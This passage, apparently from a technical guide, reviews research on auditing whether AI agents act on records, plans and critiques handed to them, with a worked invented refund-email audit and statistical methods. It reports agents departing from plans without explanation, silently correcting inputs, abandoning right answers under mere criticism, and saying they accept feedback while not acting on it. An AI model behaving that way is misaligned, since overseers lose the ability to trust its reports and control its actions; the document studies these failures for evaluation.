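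Gong and colleagues also checked whether the receivers were just changing their answers at random. They ran pairs of trials with the same number of calls to the model and included the draft in only one trial of each pair. On a database-query benchmark, GPT-4o mini went from a right answer to a wrong one 17 times with the draft and twice without it.

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on newer closed models. The researchers studied agents that receive notes from earlier attempts at similar tasks. Some notes were full records of what an agent had done, and others were short lessons drawn from those records. On most tasks, agents failed more often when the full records were emptied or replaced with irrelevant ones. Corrupting the short lessons, or replacing them with strings of symbols, usually made little difference.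 The researchers found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Gemini 3 Pro when it had only the short lessons, and with GPT-5.2 in a multi-agent system.

This result is worrying because many handoff messages resemble a short lesson, but it is weaker evidence than an edit test would give. Zhao and colleagues measured whether the agents completed their tasks, and a corrupted lesson doesn't call for one particular new action. An agent that ignored the lesson and one that followed it, went off course and then recovered would both count as successes. Some of the lessons were also vague or didn't fit the task, so ignoring them was sensible. Testing whether GPT-5.2 follows a short message would require editing the message to call for a specific action and then looking for that action in the log.

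### An audit of the refund writer

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor collects 200 emails in which different customers ask how long they have to return something, without mentioning a number of days. The auditor changes `refund_window_days` from 14 to 10, 21, 45 or 60, using each value for 50 emails. All four differ from the writer's prior of 30. The auditor also removes the writer's access to the policy page, because a writer that could read 14 there would have a good reason to reject the edited value.

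Before editing the records, the auditor runs the writer twice on each one to see how much its replies vary by chance. The two runs give different return periods for 7 of the 200 emails. No reply in either run contains the figure that the auditor later puts into that email's record, so chance explains almost none of the matches that appear after the edits.

Chance would matter more with a true-or-false field, because a reply could change to only one other value. If 12% of replies omit the receipt when `receipt_required` is true, and 70% omit it after the auditor changes the field to false, the auditor would subtract the 12% baseline and attribute the remaining 58 percentage points to the edit.

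The 200 edited records produce these results:

| What the writer did | Emails |
|---|---|
| Gave the edited period | 160 |
| Gave 30 days | 26 |
| Gave some other period | 8 |
| Reported a conflict and sent no reply | 6 |

The follow rate is 160 out of 200, or 80%. With only 200 trials, the writer's underlying rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p*, *n* trials and *z* = 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence, its limits are:

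[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 74% to 85%. The auditor can say with some confidence that the writer departs from the record in at least one case in seven. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many emails.

At a shop with a real window of 30 days, a check of ordinary replies would have shown at least 93% agreement with the record, because the 26 replies that relied on the prior instead of the record would have looked like successes.

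The 40 failures don't all need the same fix. In the largest group, 26 replies gave 30 days, a figure that came from the writer's prior. The auditor could rerun each of these emails a few times to find out whether the writer falls back on 30 days consistently or only sometimes.

Someone has to read the eight replies with other periods one by one. A reply that gave 14, the figure before the edit, would suggest that the input still contained a copy of the original record. That would be a fault in the test, which the auditor should fix before running the case again. A reply that gave the right number for a different item would suggest that the writer had misread the question.

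The six conflict reports belong in a separate group. No policy page contradicted the record, so the writer had no grounds under the developer's instructions for reporting anything, and each report wasted the time of whoever dealt with it. But no customer got a wrong answer, and the developer can see what happened. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts altered reasoning into reasoning models, makes a similar distinction, classing one example of a model correcting itself as faithful but "silent correction" as unfaithful.

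The interval of 74% to 85% assumes that the 200 results are independent. They wouldn't be if the auditor had used only 20 emails and made ten edits to each, because a writer that mishandles an email once will tend to mishandle it again. With *k* edits per email and a correlation of *ρ* between results from the same email, 200 edits are equivalent to about 200 ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For *k* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.3, that is about 54, and the interval widens to 68% to 89%. Li and colleagues accounted for this in their own experiments by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result many times from random resamples of the data. They resampled whole questions, keeping all the runs on each question together.

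Suppose the developer now tells the writer never to state a return period from general knowledge, and the auditor repeats the same 200 edits. The writer follows 20 records that it had not followed before and misses 4 that it had followed, so the follow rate rises from 80% to 88%. Because both runs used the same emails, the auditor can test the change using only the 24 results that differ, even though the interval for the new rate, 83% to 92%, overlaps with the old one. If the new instruction had no effect, each of the 24 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would happen by chance only about 1.5 times in 1,000. This is McNemar's test, which Gong and colleagues also used for paired comparisons.

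So far the auditor has measured only whether the writer follows the record when it has no better source. The auditor should then restore the writer's access to the policy page, which still lists 14 days, and run the same edits again. Every edited record now contradicts the page, and the developer's instructions require the writer to report the conflict each time. If the writer still gives the edited period in most of its replies, it is copying whatever it receives.

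## Plans: does the executor carry out the steps it was given?

The refund record called for one email, so a single reply showed whether the writer had followed the record. A plan is harder to check because the agent that carries it out, the executor, may take dozens of actions and return to earlier steps. The finished work can also look much the same whether or not the executor followed the plan. An auditor therefore has to score the trace, the stored record of what the executor read, wrote and did.

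### Scoring a run against its plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for agents that fix software bugs. The usual plan has four phases. The agent navigates the code to find the fault, reproduces the bug by writing a test that fails, patches the code, and validates the patch with new tests. A program labels each action in the agent's trace with its phase.

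Suppose that a plan has *m* phases and that the agent performs *k* of them at least once. Let *L* be the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances come in the planned order, and *u* the number of kinds of unplanned phase in the trace. The measures are:

phases performed = *k*/*m*

order = *L*/*m*

penalty for unplanned phases = *m*/(*m* + *u*)

overall compliance = the cube root of the three multiplied together

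The last is a geometric mean, so a low score on one measure lowers the whole result. Liu and colleagues illustrate the measures with real runs. In one, the agent reproduced the bug first, navigated only at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. It performed all four phases, and three of them (reproduce, patch, validate) were in the right order. Another agent navigated, patched and submitted its work without writing any tests. The third row below is an invented example in which the agent follows the plan exactly but also runs the project's existing tests, which the standard plan doesn't mention.

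| Run | Phases performed | Order | Unplanned phases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases, navigation late | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Reproduction and validation skipped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All four in order, plus existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

Skipping a phase lowers the agent's score twice, because a missing phase can't be in the right order either. Extra actions within an unplanned phase don't increase the penalty, since *u* counts kinds of phase, not actions. None of the measures assess quality, so an agent that patches the wrong file still gets credit for performing the patch phase.

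The overall score also gives every phase equal weight. If a plan begins with a binding step, such as backing up a database, and the agent skips only that step, it scores 0.8, 0.8 and 1, or 0.86 overall, which is higher than many harmless runs would score. Binding steps therefore need their own pass-or-fail checks. *MANTRA* (2026) generates such checks from procedure manuals and applies them to the traces of tool-using agents. None of the six models tested reached very high compliance over 285 tasks, each run five times.

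### Habits from training

Liu and colleagues scored 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that gives a language model the tools and prompts it needs to repair code. The runs used four models, all older than the leading ones of December 2026: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The tasks were real bug reports from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The study compared eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase missing, two with extra phases, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. Every plan came from the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, rather than from another agent.

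Comparing these settings amounts to an edit test, and the runs without a plan show why the test was necessary. Even in those runs, Devstral-small mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated, as the standard plan prescribes. An auditor who had tried only the standard plan would have credited the plan with behaviour that the model had learned in training. The two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched when they had no plan.

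These habits persisted when the plan changed. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often still reproduced the bug after the researchers removed that phase from the plan. This shows that the step came from somewhere other than the plan, though doing a step that a plan merely omits isn't disobedience. Under the standard plan, every model except Devstral-small tended to skip reproduction, even though the plan included it. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but skipped or reordered many of the plan's phases. When a longer plan added runs of the existing tests at the beginning and end, DeepSeek-V3 performed fewer than 60% of the phases and Devstral-small about 95%.

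In the reordered plan, the agent was to patch first and write the reproduction test afterwards. Devstral-small usually kept to its habit of writing the test first. Its order score was 0.75 on the issues it resolved, which is exactly what an agent gets for keeping the old order. But the scores in this setting are hard to use, because the labelling program counts a new test as reproduction only if it comes before the first change to the code, and as validation if it comes later. Unless the researchers adjusted that rule, an agent that followed the new order perfectly could not have scored above 0.75, and none of the averages did. The finding about Devstral-small still holds, because the labels show that it tested before it patched.

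Leaving a phase out of the plan did more harm than giving no plan. With no plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small resolved only slightly fewer issues than with the standard plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse with a plan that lacked validation, and both models did notably worse with one that lacked reproduction. A likely explanation is that a model without a plan tests out of habit, whereas a plan that omits testing partly suppresses that habit. The traces fit this explanation, since both models reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out reproduction than when they had no plan. So the models followed the plan to some extent, even though doing so made their results worse.

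DeepSeek-R1 did very badly with the incomplete plans, but this result needs more caution because in 349 runs without the reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format and the program rejected them. Adding a harmless final step, a summary of the changes, caused the same failure in 413 runs. The model seems to have been sensitive to almost any change in the prompt, good or bad. The "bad" plans in this study were also incomplete rather than false. None sent the agent to the wrong file or told it to make a change that would break the program, so the study provides little evidence about how an executor responds when a planner gives it incorrect instructions.

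Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort alternating between navigating and patching, and never reached validation. The average covers only 31 of the 266 Python tasks, because the models solved so few that the researchers kept only those that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. On these tasks, agents often checked their patches with the project's existing tests, which is reasonable in a large project, but the measures count this as an unplanned phase and give no credit for validation.

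### When leaving the plan is sensible

Compliance with the plan was not consistently linked to success. Successful runs were more compliant than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, and the difference was statistically significant. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, failed runs were slightly more compliant, but this could also easily be chance (p = 0.285).

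GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder problems. When a bug report seemed to contain everything the model needed to find the fault, it often went straight from navigation to the patch. Because it also failed more often on hard problems, the compliant runs would include more failures even if following the plan did no harm. Compliance can also look more helpful than it is. A run that breaks down early misses the later phases and leaves the bug unfixed, so compliance and success will be correlated even if neither causes the other. An auditor can avoid much of this confounding by comparing several runs of the same task.

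In 96 cases across the four models, a model fixed an issue with no plan after failing to fix it with the standard plan. Most of these were probably luck, since only 31 involved a model that had failed the issue in all three of its runs with the standard plan. When the researchers read the traces, they found a common cause of the failures. The plan required a reproduction test, and the model wrote a faulty one and then got stuck trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the model may have seen the fix during training, in which case it had no need to investigate.

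Users complain far more often about agents that go off course than about agents that fail to adapt. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, and 763 of the reports (11.5%) describe an agent departing from the expected course, for example from a plan it had agreed with the user. Only 35 (0.5%) describe an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. The reports don't show how often a departure is justified, because few people report an agent that left a bad plan without saying so and got the job done. They do suggest that unexplained departures often annoy users.

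The events just before an agent leaves its plan can help show whether it had a good reason to leave. The logs of *Tycho* (2026), an agent that plays the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, include these events. One version of the agent received 198 plans. In 78 cases, its moves matched the plan until the level ended. In another 48, they stopped matching after the log had recorded a contradiction, which is when a developer would want the agent to drop the plan. The remaining 72 cases are the ones worth examining. Even the matches are weak evidence that the agent followed its plan, because the logs show only that its moves agreed with the plan, not that it took them from there.

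Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor compliance as a signal rather than try to maximise it. That seems right for advisory steps, but not for binding ones.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

An agent might keep to a plan more closely if it wrote the plan itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this on three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan for a task and then tried to carry it out in an ordinary agent loop, choosing one action at a time based on the last result. The plan stayed in the prompt, but the program did not enforce it.

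A rule-based checker matched the planned steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step the checker could score appeared in the planned order, though the agent could do other things in between. One plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent looked at a second countertop on the way, which didn't count against it.

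| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs that kept the whole plan in order |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a simulated home | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | Multi-step tasks on websites | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in software | 12–25% |
| WebArena | Finding information and acting on websites | 42–68% |

Each range covers the three models. (The paper's abstract gives 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench.)

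Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 followed 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven, while Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%. No model followed more than about 1% of plans with eight to ten steps. Some decline is inevitable because a plan counts as followed only if the agent carries out every step in its place. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step correctly, whatever the plan's length, would follow 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. DeepSeek-V4's figures are close to that, but Gemma's fell much faster.

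All these percentages are rough, because people don't agree on what counts as keeping to a plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Liu and colleagues got near-perfect agreement, but on the much easier question of which phase a single action belongs to.

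Oota and colleagues also define a scale for adherence, which asks how much of the plan the agent completed. A language model reads the plan and the trace and gives a score:

- 3 if the agent completed all or nearly all of the important steps, with evidence in the trace;
- 2 if it followed most of the plan but left out at least one meaningful step, or completed it only partly;
- 1 if it followed only a small part;
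- 0 if it did not meaningfully follow the plan.

The judge must ignore whether the plan was good and whether the task succeeded. It must also ignore extra actions and retries unless they replaced a planned step. If the executor openly revised the plan, the judge scores the executor against the revised version.

The paper's adherence tables give the share of planned steps completed, but only for a second set of executors, which the researchers built to enforce plans. One executor works through a fixed plan. On ALFWorld, it completed 86% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model. Another revises the remaining steps after each result. It completed 100% of its planned steps with every model, but that figure overstates how well it follows plans, because the plan kept changing to fit what had happened. With DeepSeek-V4, it succeeded on only 63% of the tasks.

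Enforcing the fixed plan had very uneven effects on success. Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 15% to about 52%, but Qwen's barely changed, at 54% and 55%. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 fell from 47% to 37%. The plans differed between the two set-ups, so enforcement may not explain all of each change. Still, the WebArena result is consistent with agents benefiting from the freedom to leave a plan on websites, where a page often lacks what the planner assumed it would contain. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen resolved 37% and 30% of the issues but completed every step of a fixed plan in only about 1% of runs, so most of their successes must have come from unfinished plans.

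On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 scored 48% with an unenforced plan and 92% with an executor that tries several plans and keeps the best attempt. Extra attempts don't account for much of that improvement, since three attempts without a plan, judged in the same way, reached only 53%. But the gain can't all be attributed to following the plan, because this executor differs from the ordinary loop in many other ways.

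### Plans from a separate planner

In one of these studies the agents followed a developer's plan, and in the other each model wrote its own, so neither involved a handoff between agents. Fewer experiments use a separate planner, and most of those measure whether the task succeeded, not whether the executor carried out the steps.

Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026), in *OptAgent*, measure whether agents carry out the plan they are given. In their system, which manages energy use in buildings, an orchestrator writes a plan that assigns tool calls to specialist agents, such as one for heating and cooling. The researchers compared the planned calls with the actual ones in 2,650 runs, which covered 25 pairings of larger and smaller models. The specialists followed the plan in 82.7% of runs. When they departed from it, they most often dropped a tool call (59% of departures) or changed a call's parameters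 (20%). They seldom added a call.

Accuracy was much lower in runs where the executor dropped calls. In runs where it changed the parameters, accuracy was about 10% higher than in runs that followed the plan. The parameter result is the most direct evidence that an executor can improve on another agent's plan, but it is weak because it comes from roughly 93 runs, and with four kinds of departure tested, one result at p = 0.045 would not be surprising by chance alone. The result is still plausible, because a specialist that knows its own tool may spot a wrong setting more easily than a missing step.

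The accuracy figures also favour following the plan, because the benchmark scores a run by comparing its tool calls with an expected list. A specialist that drops a call from a correct plan loses marks regardless of the effect on the building. Even so, runs that followed the plan averaged only 52.5%, which suggests that many specialists were faithfully carrying out wrong plans.

Specialists smaller than the orchestrator followed its plans 86.6% of the time, and those larger than the orchestrator followed them less often. However, the smallest specialists had the lowest rate of any size, at 77.9%, possibly because they were unable to carry out the plan rather than because they chose not to.

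Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, kept the executor the same and changed who wrote the plan. The executor was Qwen3-Coder-30B, working on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified inside Claude Code, with an instruction to follow the plan it received:

| Author of the plan | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The executor itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
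| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The executor resolved 48 more issues with Sonnet's plans than with its own. Every planner worked under the same limits, so the difference must come from the plans' content, and the executor must have used some of it. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for GPU code. Plans from stronger models helped weaker models, and helped more when both models belonged to the same family.

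These results don't show that the executor followed the steps. A planner in the *DCAS* experiment could spend up to 500 turns reading the code before it wrote anything, so its plan may well have named the faulty file. An executor that used the file name and ignored the rest would also have resolved more issues. Opus is generally more capable than Sonnet, but its plans helped less. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans may spell out the steps more fully, while Opus's may rely on reasoning that a small executor can't supply. Scoring the traces against the plans would help test that.

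Developers can also make an executor follow its instructions more strictly. In *BEAGLE* (2026), a system that imitates students learning to program, one agent decides what the student would try next and another writes the code. The second agent receives the first agent's directive as a hard constraint. According to the paper, it carries out flawed directives even though it can see the code and the error messages and could write a better fix. This is the right behaviour for a simulated student, but in a repair pipeline the same prompt would make the executor turn the planner's mistakes into bugs.

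The clearest tests of editing a separate planner's instructions come from robotics, where the executor is a controller that moves an arm, not an agent that writes text. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), the planner sends the position where a movement should end. Erasing that position changed the robot's actions by only 0.6% as much as random variation did, and the success rate didn't fall. The controller relied on the camera image and barely used the plan. A design that made the controller depend heavily on the planned position reduced the success rate to 15%, because the robot no longer used the image to correct its course. A design with a weaker dependence made the robot respond to both the position and the image.

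A controller is unlikely to learn to use a plan if it can choose the right action from the scene alone. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) trained on pairs of examples in which the same scene required opposite choices, so that the scene alone was not enough. The plan then had more influence, and the robot went to the bowl that the plan named in 97% of grasps for one command and 67% for the other.

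An auditor can apply the same idea to a planner that writes text. Each test task should allow at least two reasonable courses of action, so that the executor can't infer the plan from the task and an edit can switch the plan from one course to the other. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) lists controls for separating the effect of a plan's content from the effect of its presence in the prompt, including filler text of the same length and the same plan with its steps shuffled. If an executor does as well with the shuffled plan as with the original, it may be using the facts in the plan, but it isn't following the order of the steps.

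## Critiques: does the solver act on the reviewer's findings?

Unlike a plan, a critique reaches an agent that already has an answer, so the auditor can compare the answers before and after the critique. Suppose the refund writer's draft email promises 30 days, and a reviewer points out that the record gives 14. The writer might send the draft unchanged, replace the 30 with another wrong figure, or correct it to 14. If the auditor counts only wrong emails, the auditor can't tell whether the reviewer missed the error, the writer ignored the reviewer, or the writer tried to fix the draft and failed.

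### Detection, uptake and repair

To separate these failures, the auditor has to count three events. Detection means that the reviewer finds a real error. Uptake means that the solver, the agent whose answer is under review, changes its next answer after a correct warning. Repair means that the new answer is right. The rates are:

precision = correct warnings ÷ all warnings

uptake rate = answers changed after a correct warning ÷ correct warnings

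repair rate = answers fixed after a correct warning ÷ correct warnings

The repair rate equals the uptake rate multiplied by the share of changed answers that are right. If a solver receives 100 correct warnings, changes 40 answers and gets 10 of them right, its uptake rate is 40%, a quarter of its changes are right, and its repair rate is 10%. A more precise reviewer would not help with the 60 answers the solver left unchanged.

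Precision doesn't count the errors a reviewer misses, so a reviewer can score well by issuing warnings only when it is sure. It also doesn't measure whether the advice that comes with a warning is right. If a reviewer correctly rejects "30 days" but wrongly recommends 21, its warning still counts as correct.

### A review pipeline against open discussion

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured all three events on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b played every role, including the evaluator that compared submitted answers with the correct ones.

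The researchers compared two ways of organising a review. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor produces a candidate answer, and a reviewer either approves it for submission or sends it back. In the open discussion, three peers work on one shared candidate. They speak one at a time, and each can approve, reject or revise it. The group submits the candidate only when all three approve. The researchers also tested a single agent with one attempt and a single agent that, like both groups, could retry after a failed submission.

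| Design | Right at first submission | Right in the end | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| Single agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

The discussion was the most accurate design but used the most tokens, about 5.4 million more than the pipeline for each additional problem solved. On the easiest problems, neither design scored more than about 2 points above the single agent with retries. On harder problems (levels 6 to 9 of 10), the pipeline scored about 10 to 16 points above the single agent, and the discussion about 14 to 20.

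The pipeline had the more precise reviewer, so its lower accuracy can't be explained by less precise reviews. The next table gives the review measures and those from a smaller replication that used Google's Gemma 3 27B for the agents on 835 of the problems.

| | Pipeline, gpt-oss | Discussion, gpt-oss | Pipeline, Gemma | Discussion, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer precision | 0.861 | 0.644 | 0.881 | 0.722 |
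| Uptake rate | 33.6% | 93.5% | 9.2% | 74.2% |
| Repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% | 0.9% | 17.4% |
| Right in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% | 65.6% | 58.7% |

With gpt-oss, a correct warning changed the next answer in 34% of cases in the pipeline (1,766 of 5,253) and 94% in the discussion (4,876 of 5,214). Stricter rules for deciding whether two answers were the same barely changed these rates. In one pipeline run, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one.

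The difference in uptake explains only part of the difference in repair. About 15% of the pipeline's changes produced a right answer, compared with about 31% of the discussion's (repair rate divided by uptake rate). If the pipeline had changed its answers as often as the discussion did, with the same success per change, its repair rate would have been about 14%, half the discussion's. The pipeline's solver therefore seems to have had trouble acting on critiques, as well as a tendency to ignore them.

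The pipeline's tendency to keep its answers also had a benefit. When the reviewer wrongly flagged a right answer, the pipeline kept it 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the discussion. Combining these figures with the repair rates gives a rough estimate that, for every 100 warnings, the pipeline would fix about 4 wrong answers and abandon about 1 right one, while the discussion would fix about 18 and abandon about 10. The discussion still comes out ahead, but by much less than the repair rates alone suggest.

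### Why the comparison does not isolate uptake

The two designs differ in who sees the candidate, who may change it, who speaks when and who must approve the result. The discussion also averaged 4.23 rounds of reflection per problem, compared with 1.17 in the pipeline. When Yang and colleagues allowed the pipeline more reflection, its average rose to 2.06 rounds and its final accuracy rose to 86.3%, so extra rounds probably explain some of the accuracy gap. The researchers also varied how critiques reached the pipeline's solver, by forcing it to acknowledge them or by placing them directly in its working context, but they describe this evidence as directional rather than causal.

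The two uptake rates don't measure quite the same behaviour. In the pipeline, uptake requires a separate executor to write a new answer, but in the discussion, the peer that finds an error can revise the shared candidate itself. Some of the discussion's 93.5% may therefore come from critics correcting the answer themselves, not from other agents acting on their messages.

The Gemma results show why a developer shouldn't choose a design by its uptake rate. Uptake was again far higher in the discussion, but the pipeline solved more problems. The discussion got 38.3% of problems right at first submission, less than the 42.6% Gemma got right in a single attempt on its own. The peers may have talked one another out of right answers.

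### Answers that change for other reasons

An uptake rate measures how often the answer changes after a critique, but it does not show whether the critique's content caused the change. Some solvers give up an answer whenever anyone criticises it, and others would have found the error on a second look without the critique.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) shows how a solver can change its answers just because they are criticized. The study returned a chemistry model's earlier answers to it with a verdict that didn't depend on whether they were right. When told its answers were wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers, depending on its stage of training, but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Such a model could seem attentive to criticism if only uptake were measured. However, the verdict gave no reasons, so the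 model had little information to help it reconsider its answers.

Detailed feedback doesn't always help. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students who held a particular misconception. The models changed their answers about as often when the feedback addressed a different misconception as when it addressed the one they were given. Models that could solve the problem unaided changed their answers at high rates under every kind of feedback, so some may have been dropping the role rather than acting on the feedback.

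To find out how much a second look achieves by itself, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, compared feedback with plain retries. Thirteen open-weight models took turns as student and teacher, and each student had up to ten attempts at a problem. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over the first attempt, in percentage points:

| Task | Retries without feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
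|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retries alone produced between 43% and 56% of the gain that students made with their best teacher. The true share may be a little higher, because choosing the best of many teachers for each student partly selects for luck, which inflates that gain. When a pipeline improves after a review step, much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attempt.

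More capable solvers can fix more problems without a critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked a large and a small model to improve responses that the researchers had deliberately damaged. The large model fixed the problem in 86.3% of cases without feedback and 95.6% with it, while the small model fixed it in 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. Counting only the cases fixed with feedback would greatly overstate the critique's effect, especially for the large model.

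A stricter control, like the mismatched messages in Zhang and Emu's experiment, is to give the solver a critique that belongs to a different task. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, did this with writing tasks. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts, which had an average score of 72.33, under four conditions:

| Critique supplied | Gain in writing score |
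|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice, the same for every draft | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A critique of this draft | +2.78 |

The solver scored 1.77 points higher with the matching critique than with the best control, so the critique's content mattered. But generic advice alone would have produced more than a third of the improvement. An auditor can correct an uptake rate by subtracting the share of wrong answers that change after a mismatched critique, as with the baseline for the receipt field.

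### Correct feedback that solvers do not use

These controls deal with solvers that change too readily. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem in an earlier study, *FEEDBACK FRICTION*. They gave five solvers, the strongest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer so that the solver couldn't copy it. In one simple case, a solver subtracted 2 golf balls from the original 58 instead of the remaining 35, and the feedback identified exactly that step.

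Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. It stayed below the target, the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the good feedback it got. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the target on AIME (hard competition problems) and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

The solvers did use some of the feedback. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Both conditions allowed ten attempts, so the difference must come from the content of the feedback.

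To explain the remaining failures, the researchers had o4-mini classify the questions that the two Claude versions never solved. Depending on the dataset and solver, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to resistance to clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others to faults in the feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. But "resistance" may cover both solvers that disregard a correction and solvers that can't carry it out. No model exceeded 20% accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers under unfamiliar base-16 rules, for example. Lack of skill seems at least as likely a cause there as disregard for the feedback.

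Jiang and colleagues tested several other explanations and ruled them out:

- Familiar subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, showed no consistent pattern of greater resistance.
- Problems that needed more reasoning steps were hardly more likely to cause it.
- Different models got stuck on different questions, so a common set of unusually hard questions was not to blame.

Presenting the exchange as a conversation instead of one long prompt also made little difference.

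The researchers changed their conclusion about confidence. The June 2025 version of the paper had ruled out overconfidence, but the September revision reported that confident solvers resisted correction more. It measured confidence by semantic entropy. The researchers sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated

*H* = −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*)

where *P*(*C*) is the estimated probability of group *C*. If all 50 answers agree, *H* is zero. Solvers with *H* near zero hardly improved after feedback, while those with higher values corrected roughly 40% to 80% of their errors. This result is partly circular, because the researchers drew the samples after the solver had seen the feedback. A solver that ignores feedback and keeps repeating its old answer will have low entropy for that very reason.

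A solver may say it accepts a critique and still not act on it, so its next answer has to be checked. When asked after receiving feedback, the solvers said they understood it more than 95% of the time and said they would update their beliefs more than 96% of the time, but they still failed to make many of the corrections.

Models made much better use of feedback in later work on a different kind of task. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields that included law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist averaging about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. After each attempt, the model received the items it had missed. By the fifth attempt, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate had risen from 18.7% to 98.4%. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the solvers that had levelled off below its target in the earlier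 study, rose from 8.4% to 93.3%. Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points, so retries can't explain these improvements.

Lee and colleagues also gave two models feedback on only half of the checklist items. The models fixed most of the problems it covered and made little progress on the rest, which is strong evidence that they were acting on its content. This feedback was probably easier to use than a hint about a mathematical error, since the solver can learn almost exactly what to add from a missed checklist item. Results varied even among strong models. GPT-5 started at 27.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, but reached only 79.0%. The small Llama 3.1 8B finished at 30.1%.

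Training may explain some of these differences. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that models trained on dialogues between a teacher and a student became more likely to revise their answers, while models without this training tended to repeat their first ones.

### Matching the critic to the solver

Results from Cupiał and colleagues suggest that a developer whose solver ignores critiques would often gain more by changing the solver than by using a stronger critic. The same thirteen models served as both students (solvers) and teachers (critics), but the choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher only 1% to 12%. In 29% to 41% of the comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the teacher that solved fewer problems itself got better results.

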